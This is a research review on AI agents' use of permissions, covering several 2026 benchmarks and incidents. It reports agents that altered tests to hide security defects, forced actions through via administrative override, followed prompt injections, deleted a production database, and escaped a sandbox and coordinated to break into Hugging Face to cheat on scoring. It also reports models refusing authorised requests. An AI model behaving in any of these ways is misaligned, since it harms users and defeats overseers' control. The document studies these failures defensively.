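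The Irreversibility Budget, a 2026 proposal by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler summarised by Parkinson and colleagues, counts any loss that remains after recovery against a budget for a set period. Once the budget runs out, further actions need an exception. Software outside the model calculates how much of the budget is used, so an agent can't lower the figure by arguing. The budget applies across a fleet of agents, so many small losses don't go unnoticed just because each seems acceptable by itself.

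In an invented example, a company's agents share a budget of $10,000 a day. Deleting a $1 million database with no backup would cost $1 million, so the system would refuse. With a working backup from an hour ago, the company might lose only $2,000 of recent orders, so the deletion could go ahead, and the budget would cover four more like it that day. The permission and the command are the same in both cases, but the charge differs by a factor of 500. This rewards an agent for making a backup first, provided the system tests the backup and keeps it where the same command can't delete it, unlike PocketOS's backups, which were lost along with its database.

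The method requires estimating a loss before it happens. That may be feasible for a deleted database, but the harm from leaking private code depends on who reads it and what they do with it. The budget also doesn't account for unused permissions, so it would complement elastic least privilege, not replace it.

### Reporting and giving back

An agent should report any lasting change it makes, anything it had to leave undone, and any credential it finds that it shouldn't have. Writing a report takes almost no effort, but reading one takes time, and users will probably skim a list of 300 tool calls just as they would 300 permission prompts. The report should therefore start with whatever is hardest to reverse. Software can keep the full list in a log, which also guards against the agent leaving something out. Parkinson and colleagues' design includes a log where the system can add entries but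 never change existing ones.

A reader can't tell from a log whether a fix was genuine. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents first spent ten sessions fixing outdated tests for code that worked. They then got 50 cases where the test was correct and the code, which they couldn't edit, was broken. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem.

In the 27 cases that involved security, three of the five Claude models tested hid the defect in 77–80% of runs with notes from the earlier sessions, and in at most 15% without them. One defect gave unknown users administrator rights. Most of the altered tests treated the faulty result as correct, so they would fail if somebody later fixed the code. A user who asks the GitHub assistant to fix a failing build might see only that the build now passes. An agent that can push code should therefore report each test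 change separately and explain why the old test was wrong.

An agent should give back authority when it finishes the step that needed it, which may be well before the task ends. The drawback is that the agent must ask again if it needs the access later. Parkinson and colleagues' scheme charges more for repeated requests, which could encourage an agent to keep the access it has.

Leases handle most of this automatically, so the duty matters mainly for access that no lease covers. For example, an agent may have created a new login key or scheduled a job that will keep running after the agent finishes. Anthropic's automatic check has rules against both. If a task requires one, the agent should remove it afterwards or tell the user it is still there.

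### What developers ask of their models

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, covers several of these duties. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid delays from waiting for people where it can, for instance by making its choices clear and reversible while it keeps working. Claude should be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then. If another agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat this as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself.

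These duties depend mainly on the action and the stakes. Anthropic's guidance on power is closer to a duty based on access. Under that guidance, Claude should use the power it has with restraint, refuse power it shouldn't have, and cooperate when people take power away. But the guidance doesn't set levels of access at which particular precautions begin, so Claude has to judge how much restraint a new credential requires.

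OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on authorisation. In the September 2025 version, OpenAI told models to work within an agreed scope that covers acceptable sub-goals, side effects and use of resources. The user must explicitly confirm a scope with high autonomy, such as one that involves sub-agents or significant resources, so the duty to ask depends partly on access. The scope should also include a timer or similar mechanism that stops the work unless a person renews it. Models may not accumulate computing power, data or credentials as ends in themselves.

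OpenAI revised the Model Spec in autumn 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so these duties have probably changed little. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. In *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, Loupia (2026) reports that OpenAI now asks models to understand an instruction's purpose before applying it. This could help with the memory problem, since the purpose of "no need to check with me" during a clean-up has nothing to do with payments.

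OpenAI's dots, launched in September 2026, are agents that stay on and take continuing responsibility for parts of a user's life or work. Each has its own computer and can use the apps its user connects. Users give their dots goals and define what the dots can do on their own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules for taking action, "Custom Rules" that users can add, and a separate check before a dot acts.

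In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV the user bought is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy by itself but starts a refund request only once the user approves. OpenAI says it often designs agents to ask before important actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. Whether a dot asks depends on the action, so connecting another app gives it more occasions to ask without changing the rule.

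Giving back access is harder for an agent that is always on, because its responsibilities may never end. A dot that watches for refunds could need access to the user's email for years. The user would have to review its connections from time to time, or let them expire unless renewed.

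## Do agents take more power than they need, and can restraint be taught?

Even after an operator carefully narrows an agent's access, the agent still has to choose among its remaining tools. Suppose the GitHub assistant can fix a build either by editing one file or by overwriting a whole branch. Its token allows both, so the assistant decides how much power to use. Overwriting the branch would be an over-privileged choice, which means using a more powerful tool when a less powerful but sufficient one is available. In 2026 several groups of researchers measured how often agents make such choices and tried to teach them restraint.

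### Six tools that all do the job

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives an agent a task and six tools: three weaker ones with ordinary permissions and three stronger ones that reach further or skip safeguards. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so an agent never needs a stronger one. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, and the researchers discarded scenarios in which a weaker tool wasn't enough.

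The first call to each weaker tool fails with a temporary error, such as a server being down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The stronger tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. Its choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, called the normal enrolment tool and got an error message that ended "Please retry the request." Instead of retrying, it called an administrator's tool that forces the entry through without any checks, then told the user that the enrolment had gone through "via administrative override".

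Six of the eleven models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. Two small models, Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%), did worst, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B also exceeded 30%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Most over-privileged tool choices are a reaction to errors. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool than it needed in 53 scenarios. It did so immediately in only 5 of them, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The 48 later choices all followed an error, but the errors had nothing to do with permissions and gave no reason to think the task needed more power.

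*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenarios on three small models with the errors switched off. Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors and made over-privileged choices in 56.6% with them. A larger Qwen model changed even more. Llama-3.1-8B didn't change at all, because after an error it tended to call nonexistent tools instead of stronger ones.

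The kind of extra power also mattered. Qwen3.5-397B made over-privileged choices in 45.7% of scenarios where the stronger tools skipped a safety check, but in only 13.1% of those where they affected more people or systems than necessary. This fits the idea that agents react to errors, since a tool that skips the broken step looks like a way around the error, while a tool that changes more records doesn't.

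ToolPrivBench shows that agents may turn to stronger tools after an error, even if they hadn't used them before. This supports treating unused permissions as a risk, and it suggests that a duty to ask before using a stronger tool matters most just after an error. The benchmark doesn't show whether agents with more access make more mistakes, because every agent had the same six tools.

### When the request is vague

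*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with unclear requests rather than failing tools. Many agents work from "skills", written instructions for one kind of task that describe what the agent may do. FORTIS has 20 skills each for email, online shopping and file management. In one test, the model receives a request and picks a skill. In the other, it is assigned a skill, sees the full document and all 56 to 62 tools for that area, and states which tools it would call. Every skill and tool has one of five levels of power, from viewing to bulk administration, but the models don't see the levels and aren't told to prefer low ones.

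Claude Opus 4.7 picked too powerful a skill for 35.5% of the 600 requests in the first test, and GPT-5.4 did so for 52.7%. Claude Opus 4.7's failure rate rose from 3.3% when a request made the necessary power fairly clear to 77.3% when the wording suggested a wider scope than the task needed.

Convenience mattered too. In the second test, with 1,543 requests, failure rates reached 75–98% when the broader tool was easier to call. For example, to count unread emails, a model could call a narrower tool and specify the folder and account, or call a broader tool that needs no details.

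These figures probably overstate the danger. The second test counts a choice as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even a harmless one. It also counts empty or unreadable answers as failures. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate in that test (66.6%) but the lowest rate of over-privileged choices (43.8%), because it often gave no usable answer. For online shopping, no model matched the expected set of tools more than 2.2% of the time, which may be due more to the answer key than to the models.

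Claude Sonnet 4.6 made over-privileged choices in 2.6% of ToolPrivBench's scenarios but in 56.0% of the requests in FORTIS's second test. ToolPrivBench describes its tools neutrally and lets the agent stop, while FORTIS makes the broad tools more convenient and gives the model no way to ask what the user meant. If someone writes "sort out my inbox", a broad skill is a reasonable guess, though asking would be better. The rate at which agents take too much power therefore depends heavily on whether the request is clear and whether the weaker tools work.

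### Instructions and labels

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to show restraint. Yang, Bu and colleagues wrote an instruction for the agent to use the minimum permissions necessary, avoid stronger tools unless it needs them, and respond to an error by retrying or trying another tool at the same level.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues compared this instruction with labels that show how powerful each tool is. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models, making 27,456 runs including some smaller experiments. Each label gave a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. A language model drafted the labels from the tools' descriptions, without knowing which tools the benchmark counted as stronger. As a control, the researchers replaced the labels with each tool's typical response time in the same format, in case any extra text would change the agents' behaviour.

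The labels reduced over-privileged choices on seven of the eight models, by as much as 19.3 points on Qwen3.5-397B. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which started at 1.5% and had little room to improve. The response times didn't reduce over-privileged choices on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised the rate by 12.1 points, so the content of the labels produced the improvement. This is encouraging for elastic least privilege, in which Parkinson and colleagues want agents to see each tool's drawbacks while they plan.

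The results for Qwen3.5-397B show what happened in the other runs:

| Added to the prompt | Stronger tool before trying all weaker ones | Stronger tool after trying all weaker ones | Finished with weaker tools only | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 36.2% | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
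| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

With labels alone, the model mostly delayed using a stronger tool instead of avoiding it. ToolPrivBench's measure doesn't count these late uses, though they were unnecessary because each weaker tool would have worked on a second call. Together, the labels and the instruction raised the share of tasks finished with weaker tools from 18.8% to 51.1%, the combination's largest gain on any model.

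### Why labels delay escalation

In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article. Without labels or the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools, got an error from each and then used the same stronger tool. With labels and the instruction, it tried the first weaker tool again and published the article.

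A label identifies the stronger tools, but not what the agent should do when the weaker ones fail. With only the label, the model leaves the stronger tools until last, but treats three errors as enough reason to use them. The instruction to retry at the same level covers this case.

Delay may help more in practice than it did in ToolPrivBench, where the first call to every weaker tool fails, so an agent gains nothing by trying more of them once. If each weaker tool instead worked half the time, independently of the others, an agent that gave up after one would need a stronger tool in half its tasks, while an agent that tried all three would need one in an eighth.

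The instruction, however, suits this benchmark unusually well because it recommends retrying and every retry works. If a real tool is down for a day, the agent should stop and report the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did this without the instruction. It typically tried each weaker tool once and then told the user about the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the stronger tools. It finished only 19.9% of tasks, but someone with a production database might prefer that behavior.

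The best combination also differed between models. GPT-5.2 finished 68.9% of tasks with weaker tools when it had only the instruction, and 65.8% when it also had labels. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 30.0% and 20.0%. An operator would need to test the combination on its own model. Even with the best combination, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of tasks with weaker tools.

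Labels can also be wrong. On a subset of 100 scenarios, two Qwen models kept most of their improvement when the researchers replaced 30% of the cost labels with random numbers. The labels therefore don't have to be perfect, but models will also follow incorrect ones. An attacker who writes a tool's description could give a dangerous tool a low cost, so the labels should come from the operator or another trusted source.

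### Training restraint

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably produce restraint. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. On a benchmark of such requests, Ministral-8B's refusal rate rose from 0% to 79.5%, but its over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B also refused far more harmful requests, yet its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach a model to limit the privileges it uses for harmless ones, such as enrolling a student.

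The researchers therefore trained three small Qwen models specifically to choose weaker tools. The models first learned from 1,994 example runs in which an agent compared the permissions of its tools and kept going after temporary errors. They then practised on 1,199 new tasks by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outcomes. Leaving aside small adjustments for length and efficiency, a run earned:

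- 1 point for finishing with weaker tools only
- 0.3 points for using a stronger tool after trying all the weaker ones
- −1 point for using a stronger tool too early
- 0.1 points for anything else

Training reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.02%. Qwen3-4B ended at 39.71%, and a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before acting ended at 18.93%. The models kept at least 95.8% of their original scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

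But the reward has the same flaw as the benchmark. A model earns 0.3 points for trying each weaker tool once and then using a stronger one, even when a retry would have worked. Training on this reward could therefore teach some of the same delay that labels produced. The researchers also built the training tasks on the same principles as the test. In the later study, Qwen3-8B reached 16.2% with only the labels and the instruction. The two studies ran the models differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to think that training works better than a good prompt.

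*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) provides a better test of whether restraint carries over to new situations. Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks that involved a command line or tool servers. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Most of that gain came from finishing more tasks, but among runs that finished the task, the share with excess authority also fell from about 6.6% to 0.8%.

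On ToolPrivBench, however, the same training barely changed the rate, which went from 45.2% to 45.0%. The model had learned restraint in a familiar setting, but not how to react when a weaker tool fails. Tu and Tu then added 400 training tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench's, and the rate fell to 38.05%.

Adding an instruction also lowered the trained model's rate by a further 11.4 points, to 26.65%, but lowered the untrained model's rate by only 4 points. Tu and Tu tested only one small model, so larger models may behave differently, and they reported the best of three training runs. They still recommend permission gates because training can't guarantee restraint.

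### Li and Zhao's case against training

Li and Zhao argue that this whole approach has a basic flaw. They distinguish harmful text from harmful actions. Disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it from examples. The command to delete an account is different, because it can be routine or disastrous depending on whether the user authorised it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

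1. The harm in an action lies in the relation between the authority it uses and the authority the user granted.
2. The model never sees the grant.
3. Training can teach a model only about what it sees.
4. So training can't teach a model to stay within the grant.

This is why they want external checks. They also make two claims that experiments could disprove: that safety training can make an agent less safe, and that without the grant or the user's intent in its input, a model can learn only surface patterns that happen to go with safe behaviour.

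The AgentAlign results support the claim about safety training, since Qwen2.5-7B made more over-privileged choices after that training. They also support Li and Zhao's complaint about how researchers measure safety. A score based on whether a model refuses or complies is the same whether the agent completes a task with access to one folder or to the whole account.

The training results mostly don't address the rest of the argument, though they seem to contradict it. In ToolPrivBench, the agent is allowed to use all six tools, so choosing a stronger one doesn't exceed its permissions. The fault is choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs, which the model can work out from the text it is given. Successful training therefore shows that models can learn to avoid unnecessary power, but not that they can learn to respect a limit nobody has told them about.

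The same distinction weakens some of Li and Zhao's own evidence. They cite FORTIS, which they both worked on, to show that models exceed their granted authority. But its skill-selection test involves no grant and measures whether models exceed what the task needs. They also write that agents keep to least privilege from start to finish on fewer than 15% of requests. That figure comes from multiplying the rates of exact answers in two separate tests (54.8% and 26.1% for Claude Opus 4.7), so it also counts choices that were too weak as failures.

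### Showing the model the grant

A fair test of the argument would give agents a limit they couldn't guess, then compare their behavior with and without access to it. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents worked through 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, from a benchmark that deliberately leaves the scope of each request unclear.

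The agents attempted 143 actions that the benchmark's answer key didn't allow. In 132 of them (92%), the rule they broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything their tools had returned. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old experiment files linked to certain tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't say so, and the agent tried to delete someone else's. Li and Zhao are therefore right that agents often don't see what permission they have been given.

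The researchers then added to each request a statement naming the environment, owner and part of the system that the agent could change. The three agents repeated all the tasks, 384 runs in total, and never attempted an action outside the stated scope. They also finished more tasks correctly. The share that ended in the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

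Nobody had retrained the models between the two sets of runs, so the grant was missing because of how people write requests, not because models are permanently unable to read one. Training can't store grants in a model's weights, because they differ between users and change during a task. But it could teach a model to follow whatever grant it reads, just as a new employee can learn to respect spending limits without knowing what next year's limit will be. The extra benefit that Tu and Tu's trained model got from an instruction is modest evidence that models can learn this.

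Li and Zhao have two good replies. First, the statements were complete because the researchers wrote them from the answer key. A real user may forget to say whose files the agent can delete, or may not realise that the folder contains anyone else's. Second, Li and Zhao themselves list how to specify the permissions granted for an open-ended task as an unsolved problem.

Their other reply is that models don't always respect limits they can read. In FORTIS's second test, the skill document states what the agent may and may not do, yet models failed on 71–96% of requests that came close to those limits. Strict scoring explains part of this gap. The format may also matter, since a short statement about whose files to delete is easier to apply than a document of several hundred words that the model has to compare with dozens of tools.

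*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of scenarios in which the request stays the same but the authorisation changes. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should comply if a verified colleague wrote the memo and refuse if an unverified outsider did. When the models had no information about permissions or who wrote the instructions, they refused 40% of unauthorised requests. When they had both, they refused 86%.

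Individual models varied widely around the average. Even with full information, Grok 4.20 refused only 32% of unauthorised requests. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused nearly all of them, but completed only 33–61% of the authorised ones. Across all ten models, 37% of authorised requests failed. Some refusals were unrelated to authorisation. For example, a model declined because a file contained HR data, even though the user had permission to share it.

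### What enforcement still adds

Li and Zhao's conclusion is too strong given what happens when the agent is shown its grant, but external checks are still needed. Zero violations in 384 runs is an excellent result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. At that rate, an operator with 200 tasks a day would see one or two violations daily. Software that refuses to delete other people's files would stop them all, provided it covers every route to those files.

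Enforcement also holds when someone deceives the model. A token that covers one repository won't give an agent access to others, even if an attacker convinces the agent that it will. Agents read their permissions as text, so attackers can write false ones. Siu and colleagues hid false permissions in documents. Six of the ten models never acted on them, but DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 9 of 15 cases.

A second model that judges actions doesn't provide the same protection. Yang, Zhou and colleagues also tested the automatic checks built into the three coding agents. With the original requests, the checks approved 54–93% of the actions that the answer key prohibited. Stronger checking models didn't help Codex or Qwen Code, which suggests that the checks lacked information more than ability. When the researchers stated the rules and resubmitted the same actions, the checks still approved 8–26%. Sometimes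 Codex's check found little authorisation for an action but approved it because the damage seemed limited. An enforced constraint would have blocked the deletion by comparing the file's owner with the rule.

On the other hand, enforcement can stop bad actions but can't make a model carry out good ones. Siu and colleagues calculated that if software blocked every unauthorised action in their test, the share of pairs that the models handled correctly would rise only from 49% to 63%. The other 37% depend on the model recognising that it is allowed to act, which developers have to teach.

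Software can't apply an unwritten grant either, so it makes sense to write one grant that the model uses to plan and the software uses to block mistakes.

Enforcement alone is less effective when an agent has permission to use more power than it needs. If a job sometimes requires an administrator's tool, the software has to allow that tool, even when the agent uses it only because of a brief server error. But software can enforce the most useful part of the instruction, which is to retry at the same level before going higher. It could withhold the stronger tool until the agent has retried the weaker ones and the owner has agreed. If the owner is away, the agent should report the failure and leave the task unfinished, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did.

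## How agents behave once they have access

In most of the tests of restraint so far, every agent had the same tools, and researchers recorded which ones it chose. These tests don't show whether an agent behaves differently as its access grows. More access can change what an agent is able to do, what it tries to do, and how much harm the same mistake causes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the GitHub assistant mistakes a branch in use for an abandoned one in 1 task out of 100 and tries to delete it. With a read-only token, the attempt fails. With write access to a test project, the mistake costs $100 of work, so the expected loss is $1 a task. With write access to the code that customers run, it might cost $10,000, for an expected loss of $100 a task. The assistant behaves the same way in all three cases. If wide access also made it less cautious, so that it tried to delete the wrong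 branch in 3 tasks out of 100, the expected loss would be $300 a task.

A developer can test an agent with harmless permissions and reliably work out the risk of giving it dangerous ones only if access affects which actions succeed and how much harm they do, but not what the agent tries to do. If access also changes what the agent tries to do, a clean record with a read-only token is a poor guide to how it will behave with administrator access. If agents make more errors when they have more access, that would also strengthen the expected-harm argument for stricter duties.

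### How to tell the effects apart

A good experiment would give the same model the same task and rules, and vary only its access. Half the runs might use a token for one repository and the other half a token for 50. The researchers would record every attempt to break a rule, including those that software blocks, because a blocked deletion still shows what the agent tried to do.

The researchers would then compare mistakes that both groups could make, such as overwriting a file in the one repository they share. If these mistakes are more common with the wide token, the extra access has changed the agent's behaviour. Mistakes in the other 49 repositories are possible only with the wide token, so they show what the extra access lets the agent do. To measure the harm, the researchers could replay each mistake on a copy of a real system.

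An agent can respond only to the access it knows about, so it would help to add a third group that holds the narrow token but believes it has the wide one. By the usual statistical standards, the experiment would also need about 2,300 runs at each level of access to detect a rise in mistakes from 1% to 2%.

### Bank transfers with and without tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, ran a simpler version that compared models with tools to the same models without them. The setting was a simulated bank whose rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment to get around the limit.

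The researchers wrote five kinds of request: plain, ambiguous, requiring arithmetic, claiming special authority and describing an emergency. They tested two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, giving each model 50 requests of each kind in each of three settings: without tools, with tools and no blocking, and with tools and software that blocked forbidden transfers, for a total of 1,500 runs.

The table shows how often each model broke the rules. A violation means giving advice that broke the rules when the model had no tools, and attempting or completing a forbidden transfer when it had tools.

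| Request | Llama 3.1, no tools | Llama 3.1, tools | Mistral 7B, no tools | Mistral 7B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, the model was asked to send $2,000 as an internal correction. Without tools, it refused and cited the limit. With tools and no blocking, it sent $1,000 twice. With tools and blocking, it tried to send the full $2,000 and the software stopped it.

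Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools is a primary driver of unsafe behaviour, but their results are mixed. Mistral never broke the rules on plain requests, with or without tools. In emergencies, it gave bad advice as often as it took bad actions. The abstract reports perfect compliance without tools, which is true of Llama but not of Mistral. Llama broke the rules far less often in emergencies than on plain requests, perhaps because the mention of high stakes made it more careful.

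A basic weakness of the comparison is that it sets what a model says against what it does, since a model without tools can't make a forbidden transfer. Refusing is easy for a model that couldn't have sent the money anyway. It would be fairer to ask the model without tools to write out the exact transfers it would make, and then check those against the rules.

### Attempted and completed violations

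The study's most useful idea is to count attempts separately from completed violations. If a bank's software blocks every forbidden transfer, the bank loses nothing and its agent looks safe, even if the agent tries to break the rules every day. The agent could do serious damage as soon as it found a way around the software.

However, the study's main figures on this are doubtful. On requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%. Yu and colleagues take the gap to mean that blocking hid nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions. But by their own definitions, the attempts were counted with blocking on and the completed violations with blocking off, so blocking can't explain why fewer violations were completed.

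More likely, the figures combine the two settings. Llama had 100 runs with tools on these requests, half of them with blocking. If it tried to break the rules in 41 of the 50 runs in each setting, the totals would be 82 attempts and 41 completed violations out of 100. The gap between attempts and violations would then show only that half the runs had blocking.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and Mistral 7B from 2023, so newer models may behave differently. The study covers a single task. Yu and colleagues designed the requests to provoke failures, so they expect lower rates in everyday use. The study also compares having some tools with having none, so it doesn't show what would happen if the GitHub assistant, which already has tools, gained more.

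### Newer models with dangerous tools

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with more dangerous tools. Their system, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real tool servers with 122 tools for managing resources such as cloud computers, databases and email. They combined 100 ordinary requests, which needed about six tools each on average, with 50 prompt injections that gave plausible reasons for harmful actions.

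The four models, which had no extra defences, each faced 500 attacks while choosing actions step by step and another 500 while following a plan made in advance. The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average.

Using GrantBox, Zhang and colleagues found that models were somewhat more careful when an attack involved a more dangerous permission. With plans, attacks that disrupted cloud infrastructure succeeded about 74% of the time, averaged across the four models, while attacks that tampered with a user's workspace, for example by mislabelling unfinished tasks, succeeded about 84% of the time. Without plans, the figures were 89% and 94%. When the models resisted, they usually asked for confirmation because they noticed that the damage would be irreversible. The results don't compare narrow access with wide access, because GrantBox gives each agent the servers its task needs.

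This caution is real but slight. A drop from 84% to 74% cuts the expected harm by about an eighth, while taking down a company's servers might cost thousands of times as much as mislabelling a task. The caution was also inconsistent. With a plan, DeepSeek-v3 carried out 93% of the attacks that destroyed data, its highest rate for any kind of attack.

Planning made at least as much difference as how dangerous the permission was. It cut the success rate of attacks by 19 percentage points for GPT-5, 20 for Gemini 3 Flash and 9 for Qwen3-Max, but raised it by 2 for DeepSeek-v3. The agents had the same kinds of access with and without planning, so their behaviour depends on more than access.

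Researchers could also use GrantBox to make the missing comparison. It starts servers separately for each request, so they could repeat the same tasks and attacks with extra servers connected and see whether the agents made more mistakes with the tools they already had.

### The deletion at PocketOS

The three effects are harder to separate in real incidents than in an experiment, but the order of events sometimes helps. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of PocketOS's production database to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent decided on the deletion before it looked for a token.

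If Crane has the order right, finding the token made the deletion possible but didn't give the agent the idea. The token's wide reach also determined how much harm the deletion did. In this incident, then, access changed what the agent could do and how much harm its mistake caused, but not what it tried to do.

Crane and Jake Cooper, chief executive of the hosting provider Railway, agree that the token could delete the database. Their accounts differ mainly over who was to blame for what it could do. Crane says Railway gave no warning that a token created for web domains could do anything else. Cooper, quoted in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), says the customer's AI had been "granted a fully permission API token".

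The agent already had rules about destructive actions. When Crane asked it to explain why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against running destructive git commands, which change the stored history of code, unless the user asks for them. It also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation afterwards isn't reliable evidence of why it acted. The rule also didn't strictly cover deleting a storage volume, so the agent would have had to apply the rule's purpose to a new situation.

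The damage was less permanent than it first seemed. Crane at first thought the latest usable backup was three months old, and he spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway had separate disaster backups, and Leib reports that it restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane getting in touch. Railway also had a system that delayed deletions, but the agent had used an older route without it. Railway has since added the delay to that route.

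Whether a rule tying the agent's obligations to its authority would have required extra care depends on how the rule measured authority. It wouldn't have if it counted only the access PocketOS knew about. If it counted everything the agent could actually reach, it would have required the greatest care from the start, but nobody knew how much the agent could reach.

A duty to report found credentials would have been easier to apply, because the agent wouldn't have needed to know what the token could do. The agent might still have ignored that duty, but a delay on every deletion route would have protected the data either way.

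### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. Some had tasks they could not complete as instructed. Agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal system and found ways onto the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

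Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. About 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

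In the incident, access changed what the agents could do. Each step gave them the means to take the next, and because they shared what they found, one agent's discovery extended what hundreds of others could reach.

The same fault can do more harm when an agent has more access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) compares the agents' cheating with that of a well-known agent in a boat-racing game, which kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The fault spoiled the score in the game, but at Hugging Face, agents trying to beat a test gained control of another company's servers and obtained private data.

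### Did access change what the agents tried to do?

METR found that about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Until then, most had been working on other ways to cheat. Participation in the attack then rose rapidly to more than 90%. This is the most direct evidence here that access can change what agents try to do.

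Besides responding to the breakthrough, the agents influenced each other. They were reading messages from hundreds of others joining the attack, and some received assignments from agents coordinating it. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Far fewer agents might have been tempted to use the same access if each had found it alone.

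The 90% also covers only agents that had already spent at least four hours on an unauthorised message board, not all of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. METR looked at the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Almost all appeared to be seeking information about the scoring, 66 appeared to be seeking credentials or shared infrastructure more generally, and 44 appeared to be exploring opportunistically. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results in detail.

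They also relied on AI for much of the wider analysis because there were more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and METR says it made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing.

Some agents became more careful when they gained more dangerous access. One found a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided on ethical grounds not to do either, although it continued with other parts of the attack. When another agent asked whether to email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. OpenAI describes agents that refused to join at all. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

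This resembles the pattern in GrantBox, where models were somewhat more careful with the most destructive actions. But at Hugging Face, agents that wouldn't delete anything were still willing to use stolen credentials. Their caution seemed to depend more on how harmful an action looked than on whether anyone had authorised it.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure in this kind of evaluation. Running the model with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the harness and system prompt strongly affect how a model behaves, although a different harness may also change what an agent can reach. An experiment on access would need to keep the harness and system prompt the same.

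### Would a rule tied to authority have helped?

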